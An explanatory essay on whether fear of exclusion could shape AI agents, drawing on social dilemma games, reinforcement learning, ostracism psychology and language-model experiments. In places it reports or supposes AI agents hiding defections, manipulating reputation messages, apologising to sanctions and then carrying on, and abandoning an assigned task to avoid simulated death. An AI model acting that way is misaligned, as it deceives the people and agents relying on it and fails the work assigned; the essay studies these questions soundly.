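# Could fear of social exclusion shape the behaviour of AI agents?

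## Social dilemmas, learning agents and exclusion

People who share a workplace, a club or a fishing ground can shut one another out, and many of them stay honest because they could lose their place. Exclusion here means losing access to partners or to a group's shared benefits because other agents deny that access. AI agents, which are programs that observe a situation and choose actions in it, increasingly deal with each other on people's behalf. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), which tests language models in a game about collective risk, gives the examples of budget allocation, shared computing power and negotiations over common resources. Agents that can choose their partners can also refuse to deal with an agent, stop dealing with it or vote it out.

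Would that prospect change how an AI agent behaves? The answer depends on three things that are easy to run together. One is whether training can make an agent avoid exclusion. Another is whether such avoidance turns up in agents that nobody trained for it. And if agents do avoid exclusion, by whatever route, they might do it by keeping faith with their partners, or they might do it by hiding their defections and gathering allies. (Whether any of this deserves the name of fear is a further matter, and depends on what one means by the word.)

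### Two games

Most of the research uses social dilemmas, situations in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. The smallest is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and receive these payoffs, the row player's first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Row defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

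A player always earns one point more by defecting: 2 instead of 1 if the other player cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the other defects. But if both defect, each gets 0, when each could have had 1 if both had cooperated. Cooperating can also be described as giving up 1 point so that the other player gets 2, which is a useful description for experiments on reputation. When only one player at a time can give, researchers call it a donation game.

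Nothing in a single-round game deters defection. When the game is repeated, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains, a player can use its current move to reward or punish the other's earlier moves. A player can instead exclude a defector by refusing to play with it at all. The excluded player is left with its outside option, which is whatever it can still earn per round. The threat of exclusion deters defection only if that option is poor enough and future rounds matter enough to the player.

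The public goods game extends the same tension to groups. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2004) ran a version with students in *Cooperation Under the Threat of Expulsion in a Public Goods Experiment*. Each of sixteen players received 10 experimental dollars a round, and every dollar a player put into the common pot paid 0.20 to each of the sixteen, including the giver. Each player would earn 32 if everyone gave everything and 10 if nobody gave anything, but a player who gave nothing while the other fifteen gave everything would earn 40.

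### Dilemmas played out over time

In both games cooperation is a single move, with no skill to it. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, objected that real dilemmas stretch over time, and that what is cooperative or not in them is a policy: the rule by which an agent picks an action in each situation it meets. They called a game of this sort a sequential social dilemma and gave a test for it. Take some policies that count as cooperative and some that count as defecting, let them play whole games against each other, and put the average long-run payoffs in a two-by-two table like the one above. The game is a sequential social dilemma if the table passes four conditions:

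- Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection (here 1 against 0).
- Mutual cooperation beats cooperating with a defector (1 against −1).
- Two rounds of mutual cooperation beat one turn as lone defector plus one as lone cooperator (2 against 1).
- There is a reason to defect. Either exploiting a cooperator beats cooperating with it, which they call greed, or mutual defection beats cooperating with a defector, which they call fear.

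In the prisoner's dilemma, players have two reasons to defect, greed and fear. "Fear" here means the gap between the payoff for mutual defection and the lower payoff for cooperating with a defector. Readers interested in exclusion could mistake this motive for defecting for a fear of being excluded.

Their game Gathering puts two agents on a small grid with apples, which are worth 1 point each and grow back after a set time. Each agent can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice disappears for a set number of steps. Firing earns no points and helps the shooter only by leaving it alone with the apples. The researchers measured defection by how often agents fired, and varied how fast apples grew back and how long removed players stayed away. After 40 million training steps, agents that had learned among plentiful apples mostly picked apples. Agents fired a great deal if they had learned where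 apples were scarce or where removal lasted longer.

The beam in Gathering excludes a rival from the shared apples for a while, and harsher exclusion made behaviour worse. This seems to be because the beam could strike a peaceful agent as easily as an aggressive one, so behaving peacefully gave no protection and a longer removal only made firing more rewarding. Exclusion can discipline agents only if it falls mainly on those who defect.

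Some of the agents in Gathering also learned to avoid removal. Aggression fell when the researchers let agents learn from a larger store of past experience. They suggest that the extra experience improves an agent's ability to dodge the beam more than its ability to aim it. This is a very modest precursor of the behaviour in question, in which agents learned to avoid exclusion by dodging, though they were not explicitly trained to avoid it.

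In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey and get a larger reward for a capture if both are near it. Agents hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when wolves could be farther from the prey and still count as near. Bigger neural networks made agents more cooperative in Wolfpack but more aggressive in Gathering. The extra capacity helped them learn the difficult skill that each game rewards, which is coordinating with a partner in Wolfpack and hitting a moving target in Gathering.

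Researchers have since built many more such games. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects nine and states the conditions for a social dilemma with any number of players by comparing what cooperators and defectors earn on average as the number of cooperators changes. Its Clean Up game is a public goods game in which apples grow only while some agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. In one of its harvesting games, agents can guard a room full of apples and zap whoever comes in.

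### How reward changes a policy

Nobody paid the agents in Gathering to fire, and yet they learned to do it. The method behind this is reinforcement learning, in which, as Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out, an agent acts, its environment returns an observation, and the aim is the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Leibo and colleagues' agents kept an estimate, written Q(s, a), of how much reward would follow in the long run from taking action a in situation s. After each step the estimate moved a little towards what had actually happened:

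Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and "max" picks the best action a′ available there. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one round later counts compared with one now. Firing the beam brings no immediate reward but leads to a situation rich in unguarded apples, and the γ term passes the value of that situation back to firing. Agents with a higher γ therefore fired more. Patience favours actions whose rewards come later, which in Gathering meant aggression, although the theory of cooperation generally regards patience as helpful.

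The same arithmetic shows how an agent could be trained to avoid exclusion. Suppose its estimate for defecting against some partner is 5. It defects and earns 2, but the partner leaves for good, so there is nothing more to earn. The bracket is then 2 + 0 − 5 = −3, and with α at 0.1 the estimate drops from 5 to 4.7. After enough repetitions the estimate nears 2, and once it falls below the estimate for cooperating, the agent cooperates. The formula has no term for a partner or a group, so exclusion affects the estimate only through the loss of future reward.

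An agent of this kind therefore has to experience exclusion many times before it learns to avoid it. Leibo and colleagues' agents began by acting entirely at random and still made one move in ten at random at the end of that schedule, which let them discover the consequences of actions they would not otherwise have tried. Each agent also treated the other as part of a changing environment. Such an agent can learn to avoid whatever precedes a partner's departure without representing the partner's reasons for leaving.

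### Agents that read instead

A language-model agent is a large language model that observes, remembers and acts through text. Training sets its weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, and in most experiments the weights don't change afterwards. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes this to the cost and complexity of continual updates, and concludes that a frozen model facing a new task can use only what it learned in training and what fits in its context, the text it is currently processing. If such an agent behaves differently in round ten than in round one, the difference comes from that text or from chance, since these models usually have some randomness in their output.

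*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical setup, in which the prompt describes the game and tells the agent to maximise its own long-term benefit. The program adds the agent's private record of past rounds and a public log of what other agents have said about one another. Before acting, the agent writes a reflection on how to do better, which is saved to its memory and changes the model's input in later rounds, but not the model itself.

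Unlike a reinforcement learner, a language-model agent can read in its instructions that others may expel it, and act on that in the first round, before anyone has been expelled. Training on human writing, and then on human judgements of good conduct, also gives it something like human social norms, which may govern its play whatever the incentives are. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, every model contributed even when its scripted partners' play made every contribution a loss, and two kept contributing after the outcome was already settled.

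This makes it harder to find avoidance of exclusion that arises without training. A language model that cooperates under threat of exclusion might have cooperated anyway, so the informative comparison is between the same model with and without the threat, with everything else held equal. "Without training" can only mean that the experimenters did not train for it, since language models learn from human writing, which is full of people who dread rejection.

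Some researchers do change the weights. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) describes agents that are updated after each full game of hidden roles, based on how it went. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) applied ordinary reinforcement learning to several open models in three two-player dilemmas, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the moves relabelled A and B so that the models would not recognise it. The models tended to cooperate at first but became greedy in every game. A different training rule, which accounts for how an agent's actions affect the other learner's gains, produced agents that cooperated and punished greedy partners. Further training on a model's own reward can therefore erode the cooperative habits it starts with.

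### Leaving, refusing and voting out

Exclusion reaches an agent by different routes, and they make different demands on the agents that do the excluding.

The simplest form of exclusion is for a partner to leave. In the tournament in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), language models played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and a player could end a match and move on to a new opponent. A player can decide to leave using only its own experience, without anyone else's agreement. The deserted player may lose little. Under the payoff table, it loses its 1 point a round only until it finds a new partner, and a defector in a large population of strangers may always find one.

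Reputation closes that gap by letting agents refuse to help a defector who never harmed them. In Zhu and colleagues' donation game, no two agents meet twice, so the victim of a defection can't retaliate directly. But it can post a message that everyone reads, and a donor who later meets the defector may then keep its money. One defection can therefore lose an agent many partners. This depends on what agents write about each other, however, and an agent may find it easier to influence those messages than to improve its conduct.

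A group can also vote to exclude a member. In Cinyabuguma and colleagues' experiment, players saw each other's contributions after every round but the last and could then vote to expel someone. A player opposed by at least half of the group spent the remaining rounds in a second group, with an allowance of 5 dollars instead of 10. Without the vote, contributions started at 67% of what players had and fell to 8% by the fifteenth round. Among newcomers who played with the vote from the start, contributions began at 87%, soon rose above 90% and stayed there until the fourteenth round. They collapsed in the fifteenth, when there was no vote to come. The researchers infer "fear of expulsion" from this pattern, not from anything the players said about their feelings. Contributions were already higher with the vote in the first round, before anyone had been expelled. A reinforcement learner starting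 from nothing could not have responded to the threat that early, though a language-model agent that had read the rules might.

Those students voted out only the lowest or next-to-lowest contributors, and every effective vote cost the voter a little money. Their votes therefore amounted to ostracism, which is exclusion in response to conduct. Expulsion covers any removal by vote, whatever the reason, and among language-model agents the reasons can be odd. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes five agents that lived off a shared stock and passed laws written as computer code. One bill, meant to save the stock, removed four of the five agents, including its author. It passed by three votes to two, and all three votes in favour came from agents it removed. The run then continued to its twelfth round without starvation, so the votes may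 have been good policy. One episode proves little, but it is hard to reconcile with a strong aversion to exclusion in those agents.

In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), each agent must vote every round to remove another, and the agents win if few enough of them remain before time runs out. The rules take no account of an agent's conduct, including past cooperation, and an agent that wants to stay must get the votes to converge on someone else.

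## What fear of exclusion is in people and could be in a machine

An agent that steers a vote towards somebody else behaves much as a frightened person might. How far the resemblance goes depends on what fear of exclusion is in people. Psychologists have mostly studied exclusion with Cyberball, a computer game of catch that dates from 2000, and Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues (2015), in *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism*, combined 120 Cyberball experiments with 11,869 participants in all. A typical experiment goes like this:

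1. A participant sits down at a screen and learns that two other people will be playing online. In reality a program controls both of them.
2. Whoever has the ball chooses which player to throw it to.
3. In the inclusion condition, the participant gets the ball as often as the other two. In the exclusion condition, the participant gets it twice at the start and never again.
4. After about 30 throws, which take less than five minutes, the participant answers questions about mood and about four needs: belonging, self-esteem, control and meaningful existence.

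Excluded players get no explanation, and psychologists call this ostracism even though the players did nothing to cause it.

On the first thing the researchers measured after the game, excluded players scored 1.36 standard deviations below included ones (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). If scores follow a bell curve, the average excluded player did worse than about 91% of included players. On the last measure, taken about five minutes later on average, the gap was 0.76. In 19 experiments that used the standard three-player game and asked about the needs straight away, the gap was 2.05. Results varied widely, and real differences between experiments accounted for 93% of the variation in the first measure, but even the smallest of these three average gaps would count as a fairly large effect in psychology.

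Kipling Williams's need-threat model divides the reaction into three stages. Exclusion first causes reflexive pain and threatens all four needs, whoever the excluders are. The person then reflects on what happened and tries to restore those needs. If the exclusion lasts for months or years, the person gives up and feels helpless, alienated and depressed. Nobody can ethically test this last stage in a laboratory. The meta-analysis supports the immediate threat to the four needs, but gives less support to the idea that the first reaction is reflexive. Williams expected circumstances to make little difference to the first reaction and more to later ones. That pattern appeared only in measures of the needs. Across all measures, circumstances made a difference from the start.

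Mark Leary's sociometer theory treats self-esteem as a gauge of how much other people value and accept a person, whereas Williams counts it among the needs that exclusion threatens. When acceptance seems to be slipping, self-esteem drops, which feels bad and prompts the person to do something about it, as a low fuel gauge prompts a driver to stop for petrol. Leary's theory therefore covers the threat of exclusion, while Williams's need-threat model begins once exclusion has started.

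People seem to mind exclusion partly for its own sake, and their reaction does not seem to come from working out what they have lost. A place in a game of catch with strangers is worth very little, yet Zadro, Williams and Richardson found in 2004 that being excluded from one left the four needs less satisfied, even when players believed a computer was ignoring them. Van Beest and Williams found in 2006 that exclusion still hurt when catching the ball cost players money. In *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You*, excluded participants reported a worse effect of the experiment several hours after leaving the laboratory, even though the researchers had already explained the deception.

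### Being excluded and being at risk

Excluded people become less generous, but not towards everyone. Reem and Zeev-Wolf (2023), in *Ostracism and sharing in an intergroup context*, told 258 online workers that their taste in art had placed them in a Blue group, and then had them play Cyberball with two supposed Blue teammates. Afterwards each worker said how much of a $5 raffle prize, if they won it, they would share with someone who could not enter the raffle. The average amounts were these:

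| | Recipient in the Blue group | Recipient in the Yellow group |
|---|---|---|
| Included workers | $1.50 | $0.86 |
| Excluded workers | $0.63 | $0.77 |

Exclusion eliminated the extra generosity that people showed towards their own group and left their generosity towards outsiders about the same. In a second experiment, with 274 people, every recipient was Blue. Included people offered $1.49 and excluded people offered $0.73. Only two players had done the excluding, but it made no detectable difference whether the recipient had played in the game or was a Blue member they had never met.

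Exclusion affects conduct less reliably than it affects mood. Hartgerink and colleagues found weaker effects on measures that involve other people, such as donations or aggression. Experimenters measure aggression by how loud a blast of noise or how much hot sauce a participant gives someone. In *The impact of face-to-face social exclusion on university students' interpersonal cooperation behavior* (Wang, Li and Liu, 2026), 24 pairs of students played a prisoner's dilemma before and after half of the pairs received messages of rejection. The rejected students reported less trust and took less time to choose defection, but they did not defect more often. With only twelve pairs in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

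Some excluded people look for new company. In experiments that Maner, DeWall, Baumeister and Schaller published in 2007, the threat of exclusion made participants more eager to make new friends and work with others, though not with the people who had excluded them. Participants who were very afraid of being judged badly did not reach out in this way.

Most of these people had already been excluded, whereas fear concerns exclusion that has not happened yet. Someone who still belongs to a group has different reasons for acting. Pillutla and Thau (2009), in *Actual and potential exclusion as determinants of individuals' unethical behavior in groups*, treat the two situations as separate causes of wrongdoing, and later experiments support them. Kouchaki and Wareham (2015), in *Excluded and Behaving Unethically*, found that excluded people were more likely to act unethically to make money for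 themselves. The effect worked through physical arousal, measured by skin conductance.

Thau, Derfler-Rozin and colleagues (2015) found in *Unethical for the sake of the group* that people at risk of exclusion behaved unethically to benefit the group. One of the researchers explains in Chief Learning Officer's *How Exclusion Can Lead to a Company's Downfall* that employees at risk in the field study undermined people outside their workgroup to make the workgroup perform better, while participants in the experiment lied about their own performance to raise the group's. On this account, they wanted to show that they were valuable. University of Georgia's *Study details what happens when employees feel excluded* reports that people at risk are much less likely to misbehave if they expect the whole group to answer for it. This fits the account, because misconduct that harms the group would not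 earn them a place in it. The same researcher mentions other work in which people at risk tried to build trust by talking more with their colleagues.

The threat of exclusion makes people loyal to whoever controls membership. That loyalty often leads them to cooperate, as it did when students in a public goods game could vote out free-riders, but it can also lead them to cheat outsiders.

### Five things the word could mean

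"Fear of exclusion" in a machine could refer to any of these:

- *Predicted loss*: the agent looks ahead, sees that some action would lead to exclusion, and expects less reward afterwards.
- *Warning habit*: the agent has learned to change course at signs that used to come before exclusion, and does so without looking ahead.
- *Terminal avoidance*: inclusion is itself a source of reward for the agent, so it avoids exclusion even when exclusion costs it nothing else.
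- *Imitation*: the agent learned from human writing and reproduces what people say and do about rejection.
- *Felt fear*: the prospect of exclusion is unpleasant for the agent to experience.

Predicted loss and warning habits are both instrumental, since the agent avoids exclusion, or learned to avoid it, because of the other rewards it would lose. They differ in whether the agent looks ahead, and Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, makes that difference the key to fear. The theory builds on the bracketed correction in the learning rule for Q(s, a), which is called the temporal difference error. Written for situations alone, it is:

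δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the long-run reward the agent expects from situation s, and the other symbols are as before. A negative δ means that the outcome was worse than the agent expected, which Broekens identifies with distress. In this account, fear is the same negative error computed for a step the agent has only imagined. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker had already put this idea in the title of a 2016 paper, *Fear and Hope Emerge from Anticipation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. "Model-based" means that the agent has learned how its environment responds to actions and can simulate a course of action before taking it.

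Suppose an agent belongs to a group where cooperating earns 3 points a round and defecting earns 5. The others permanently exclude anyone who defects, and an excluded agent earns 1 point a round. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, continued cooperation is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + … = 30, and exclusion is worth 10. When the agent imagines defecting, the temporal-difference error is δ = 5 + 0.9 × 10 − 30 = −16, which in Broekens's terms is the agent's fear.

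An agent that can't look ahead has no such number. Broekens gives the example of a six-year-old at the edge of a ravine who feels no fear because he does not imagine falling, while his mother imagines it and holds on to him. On this theory, fear also disappears once the agent's habits fully account for the danger. If silence from its partners has always come before exclusion, a well-trained agent already assigns silence a low value, and that value doesn't drop further when the agent imagines the exclusion that follows. So the agent that avoids exclusion most smoothly may have the least fear of it, in Broekens's sense. Leibo and colleagues' agents dodged the beam using stored estimates instead of looking ahead, so they could have had a warning habit but not this kind of fear.

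Terminal avoidance of exclusion needs a reward for inclusion, such as a bonus b for every round in the group. People may have evolved a similar reward. Steven Byrnes describes a closely related one, "approval reward", which is an innate reward people get from believing that those they care about think well of them. In a machine, a programmer could simply add b to the reward function.

Language models, unlike other machines, could imitate the fear of exclusion they learned from human writing. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) says that an agent has a stake in something if it changes its behaviour when that thing is threatened. A language model can get a stake from its prompt, such as an instruction to maximise its points, or from training, where it learned to predict the writing of people who cared about such things. The paper calls the second kind an emulated stake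 and compares it to a "statistical shadow" of human behaviour. An emulated stake may not suit the model's situation, so the model may conform even when it gains nothing by doing so.

Agents can imitate people in what they do as well as in what they say. Anagnou and Salge cite a simulation by Masumori and Ikegami whose prompt told agents they would die if their energy fell below zero, but did not tell them to stay alive. Several models often abandoned a task that required crossing a lethal zone, with compliance falling to 33%. Anagnou and Salge attribute this to death's bad associations in human writing, which make a continuation that avoids death the most likely one. Exclusion also has bad associations in human writing.

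### Telling them apart

An experimenter can change one feature of the game at a time and see whether the avoidance continues. The table shows how each kind of agent should respond. It has no column for felt fear, because felt fear could accompany any of these patterns or none.

| Change to the game | Predicted loss | Warning habit | Terminal avoidance | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion becomes costless | Avoidance stops at once | Continues, then fades with experience | Continues | Continues if the text still reads like rejection |
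| Nobody can observe or report conduct | Stops | Continues if the old warning signs remain | Stops | Weakens if the text stresses secrecy |
| The last round is announced, with no vote after it | Stops | Continues if the old signs remain | Stops | Probably weakens, as it does in people |
| The wording changes but not the payoffs | No change | No change, unless the wording was the sign | No change | Changes |

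An experimenter can separate predicted loss from terminal avoidance, and measure the latter, by ensuring that exclusion loses the agent no points. In the example above, suppose the experimenter raises the outside option to w points a round. Cooperating is still worth 30, and defecting is worth 5 + 9w, so an agent that cares only about points will defect once w passes 2.78. An agent with a bonus b for each round of membership compares 30 + 10b with 5 + b + 9w, so it will cooperate until w passes 2.78 + b. The experimenter can therefore estimate b by raising w in small steps until the agent defects. If the agent still cooperates when the outside option is 3.7 points, more than it earns inside, it either values membership at 0.92 points a round or more, or is not calculating at all.

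A warning habit could produce the same result at first, because the agent has to go through exclusion a few times and find that it no longer hurts before the habit fades. The experimenter therefore needs to record the agent's choice twice. Its first choice after the change distinguishes habit from predicted loss, and its choice after long experience distinguishes habit from terminal avoidance.

Removing the observers instead tests whether exclusion has anything to do with the agent's behaviour. If the agent still cooperates in secret, it was probably following a habit or a norm of fairness rather than avoiding exclusion. A secret defection threatens neither an agent's income nor its place in the group, so an agent with a terminal reward for membership has no more reason to cooperate unseen than one that counts points.

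In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) tested whether six language models would conform to a group. Each model played a member of a twenty-person meeting that had to choose between displaying a banana and an apple. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit, said that its colleagues preferred the other, and asked for a vote. Changing one sentence of the prompt to make the ballot named instead of secret led four of the six models to side with their colleagues more often. GPT-5.1 voted much the same way under the named ballot, but conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review.

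Bito and colleagues also varied whether the voter would keep working with the group or never meet them again, which resembles announcing a last round. Four of the six models conformed more when they would keep working together, and one of the other two had already conformed every time under a named ballot. No points or other stated reward depended on the vote, so imitation is the most likely explanation. But nobody threatened the models with exclusion, and disagreeing about fruit in front of the group is a much milder risk.

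A last round can mislead as a test of terminal avoidance. In the example, defecting in the final round gains 2 points immediately. If a vote afterwards decides who stays a member for one more, unpaid round, the terminal reward would have to exceed about 2.2 points a round to stop the agent from defecting. The test would miss a weaker attachment to membership, which raising the outside option would have detected. Language models' training data also includes many accounts of people defecting in last rounds, so a collapse of cooperation at the end does not prove that the agent was calculating its payoffs.

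Rewording is the best test for imitation. A calculating agent should behave the same whether the rules describe an event as banishment or as a change of schedule, as long as it understands that the facts are the same. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) illustrates how much wording can matter. Chen's agents belonged to groups with arbitrary names and divided ten points between a member of their own group and a member of another. In one version, the prompt stated that the agent would receive nothing either way. Deleting that sentence did not change the payoffs, but the share of all-or-nothing splits fell from more than half to 25%. When agents could also keep points for themselves, a shared history made GPT-4.1 mini favour its own group by an extra 3.77 points out of ten, and a plainer wording of the same task removed the effect. Nine stronger models still showed a clear effect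 of history under every wording. These results concern favouritism, not fear of exclusion, but an experiment on exclusion that uses a single prompt and a small model could go wrong in the same way.

That leaves imitation and warning habits, which are hard to tell apart in a language model because training on text also instils habits. But a warning habit comes from episodes in which exclusion reduced the agent's reward, while imitation can appear in an agent's first game. Anagnou and Salge recommend comparing a base model, which has learned only to predict text, with versions of it that have been trained further. If avoidance appears only after training in games with exclusion, and is triggered by those games' warning signs rather than by words about rejection, it is a warning habit.

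An invented example shows how the tests work together. A language-model agent cooperates in 90% of rounds when its group can exclude defectors and in 40% when the group cannot. The possibility of exclusion accounts for the 50-point difference, but how does it raise cooperation?

When the experimenter hides the agent's moves, cooperation falls to 42%, so a general taste for fairness can explain cooperation only up to that level. It falls to 45% when the agent is told that a round is the last and no vote will follow. The agent evidently responds to whether exclusion is possible, which is evidence against a rigid habit of responding to warnings. The experimenter then raises the outside option to 3.5 points, where an agent that cares only about points would defect. This agent still cooperates 85% of the time, and continues to do so after a hundred rounds in which it was sometimes excluded and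 lost nothing as a result. It therefore seems to value membership for its own sake.

But suppose the experimenter now keeps the rules and payoffs but replaces "the others have voted to banish you" with "by majority decision you move to schedule B and will not meet these players again", and cooperation drops to 43%. The agent still loses its place by other agents' decision, so a reward for inclusion should have kept it cooperating as before. The natural conclusion is that it was responding to the language of rejection. If cooperation had stayed at 85%, terminal avoidance would have been the better explanation. Real agents will seldom give such clean results, because a single agent can calculate, follow habits and imitate at once.

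### Language models in Cyberball

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent*, put language-model agents through Cyberball itself. They used twenty agents, all running on the model Llama-3-70B, and a game of twelve throws. Excluded agents got the ball only in the first two rounds, and included agents got a third of the throws. Every agent then scored a list of statements from 0 to 9, as human participants do. The researchers repeated this with several designs, each of which added something to a basic agent with a memory and plans:

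| Added to the basic agent | Lower mood after exclusion? | Lower needs after exclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | Mostly not |
| A layered model of emotion, mood and personality | Yes | Mostly not |
| Imagining past and future scenes | No | Mostly not |
| Reflection on itself and on how others see it | Yes | Yes |

After being excluded, only the self-reflecting agents answered most of the questionnaire much as people do, reporting less belonging, self-esteem, control and sense of meaning. The agents that imagined scenes tended to picture the other players throwing them the ball, which kept their mood up.

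The same language model thus reported distress or no distress depending on the software around it. In the emotional design, the programmers partly built in the lower mood. Events raise or lower six emotions, each with a fixed position on three scales (fear has −0.64 for pleasure, 0.60 for arousal and −0.43 for dominance), and a formula shifts the agent's mood in response to the emotions that build up. In the self-reflecting design, the agent thinks about its own image and how others see it before it answers questions about belonging and self-esteem, and this thinking very likely affects its answers.

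Cyberball's fame is also a problem. Hartgerink and colleagues found at least 200 published papers that had used it by 2015, and a model trained on some of them can work out how an excluded participant should answer. Researchers also rely heavily on questionnaires with people (84% of the first measures in the meta-analysis were self-reports), but people's answers are evidence because people usually have a mood to report and notice it. It is disputed whether the same is true of language models.

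Agents' answers are a poor guide even to their own conduct. In one of Chen's experiments, a rival group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's own group for five rounds, with a neutral third group available. No GPT-4.1 agent said that it would switch groups, but when Chen offered a switch for 3 of the agent's 10 points, all of them accepted. The opposite mismatch appeared when the agent's own group turned on it. Three of the smallest models said they wanted to leave the group but kept giving to it, while most models kept eight or nine of their ten points for themselves. (The larger models' withdrawal was broader than that of Reem and Zeev-Wolf's participants, who stayed as generous to outsiders as before.) Anagnou and Salge advise measuring actions, because an agent may respond to a sanction by apologising and promising to change, and then carry on as before.

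Dong and colleagues ran a follow-up with ten observer agents. Each agent watched three players throw a ball among themselves and ignore a fourth, then joined the game. Nine of the ten threw the ball to the ignored player, and the three players then excluded them too. When the agents got the ball again some rounds later, only two still threw it to the ignored player. The other eight threw it to the excluders and gave reasons such as group harmony and wanting to be accepted.

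This is more informative than a mood score, because the agents changed their behaviour after exclusion and no points were at stake. It is still weak evidence for terminal avoidance. The researchers had no comparison group of observers who helped the ignored player and went unpunished, so some of the agents might have switched anyway. They also didn't reword the game, and they suspected that the agents had treated it as an experiment, because the agents' emotions hardly changed while they watched. Imitation would explain everything the agents did, but the prospect of acceptance still led most of them to abandon the unfairly treated player.

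### Felt fear

An agent's behaviour can show what it avoids, how much it will give up to avoid it, whether it keeps avoiding it after it stops being harmful, and whether the avoidance depends on particular words. None of this settles whether the prospect of exclusion feels like anything to the agent, because the tests above compare causes of behaviour, and a feeling could accompany any of those causes.

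People infer each other's fear from what they say and do, and from the similarity of their bodies and nervous systems. Kouchaki and Wareham could measure the sweat on a participant's skin and assume that it accompanied a feeling they knew from their own lives. A language model has no such body, and its words are weaker evidence of fear than a person's, because training on human writing would produce them whether or not the model felt anything.

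Bito and colleagues compared how the internal activity of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model changed when a ballot was named and when colleagues had better information. In roughly the first 25 layers, the two changes pointed in different directions, although both led to the same vote. Similar methods might one day find a pattern that appears whenever a model risks exclusion and causes it to avoid that exclusion. Such a pattern would be good evidence of a mechanism that serves some of the functions of fear, and much better evidence than a questionnaire. Determining whether the mechanism involves a feeling would still require a theory of consciousness.

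These theories differ on what would count as fear in a machine. Broekens explains fear by an error signal that a program can compute, which might suggest that any agent that looks ahead and expects a loss is afraid. But Broekens also defines emotions as experiences with a basis in bodily sensations, and software has no obvious equivalent of those. Anagnou and Salge argue that language models only act as though things matter to them, because the models have no metabolism and no stake in their own continuation. Someone who thinks that feelings depend on how a system processes information, and not on whether it is alive, would reject that argument, and no Cyberball result could show who is right.

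The uncertainty also applies to agents that seem calm. A developer can train a model never to express distress, so an excluded agent that reports feeling fine may only have learned to say so.

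## When the threat of exclusion makes cooperation pay

An agent that cares only about points can still have good reason to avoid exclusion. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator earns 2 points instead of 1. If all the other agents cooperate with anyone in good standing, an agent that defects once gains 1 extra point.

It also risks a loss. With probability q, the others detect the defection and exclude the agent for good, and from then on it earns only its outside option, w points a round. Otherwise they notice nothing, and the agent goes back to earning 1 a round. On average, then, the defection costs it q(1 − w) points in every later round. With a discount factor of γ, one point in every later round is worth γ + γ² + γ³ + … now, which adds up to γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is best when the loss is at least as large as the gain:

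q(1 − w) × γ/(1 − γ) ≥ 1

Solving for γ gives:

γ ≥ 1/(1 + q(1 − w))

The same threshold applies to an agent that plans to keep defecting until the others catch it, because it faces the same choice each time it isn't caught. The table gives the threshold in four cases. Its last column treats γ as the chance of another round, which may be easier to picture and doesn't change the arithmetic.

| Chance of detection (q) | Outside option (w) | Lowest γ at which cooperating is best | Average length of such a game |
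|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 rounds |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 | 3 rounds |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 rounds |
| Any | 1 | None | – |

If the others catch every defection and an excluded agent earns nothing, an agent needs very little patience to cooperate. At a γ of 0.5, all the later rounds together are worth 1 point, which is what it gains by defecting. If the others catch only half of all defections, the expected loss per round falls to half a point, so the later rounds have to be worth 2 points. If the excluded agent can also earn half a point a round elsewhere, the expected loss falls to a quarter of a point and the later rounds have to be worth 4 points. An agent that can earn as much outside the group as inside loses nothing by exclusion, no matter how patient it is or how closely the others watch.

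Detection and the outside option enter the formula only as a product, so a group that detects defections badly can compensate by making exclusion worse for the defector. But q is high only if somebody reliably notices the defection, works out who did it and tells the others, and the others then act. If each of these four steps happens 80% of the time, q is only 0.41 and the threshold with no outside option rises from 0.5 to 0.71.

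### A known last round

All of this assumes that nobody knows which round will be the last. Suppose everyone knows that the game ends after round ten. No exclusion can follow round ten, so a selfish agent defects in it. An agent excluded after round nine would therefore miss only a round in which everybody defects and earns 0. If its outside option is also 0, it loses nothing by being excluded, so it defects in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to round eight and every earlier round, so selfish agents never cooperate, however patient they are.

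Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989), in *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism*, found a solution to this problem that depends on making life outside the group worse than life among defectors. In the parable that opens the paper, members of a tribe can hunt together or fish alone, and the tribe drives anyone who shirks the hunt into the wilderness, where he can do neither.

Suppose that exclusion lasts one round, that an excluded agent scores −2 points in that round, and that γ is 0.9. An agent that defects in round nine gains 1 point but loses 2 in round ten, a loss worth 1.8 points when it decides, so it cooperates. Defecting earlier would lose it even more, because exclusion would reduce its score in the next round from 1 point to −2. Everyone still defects in round ten, but this no longer leads them to defect in earlier rounds.

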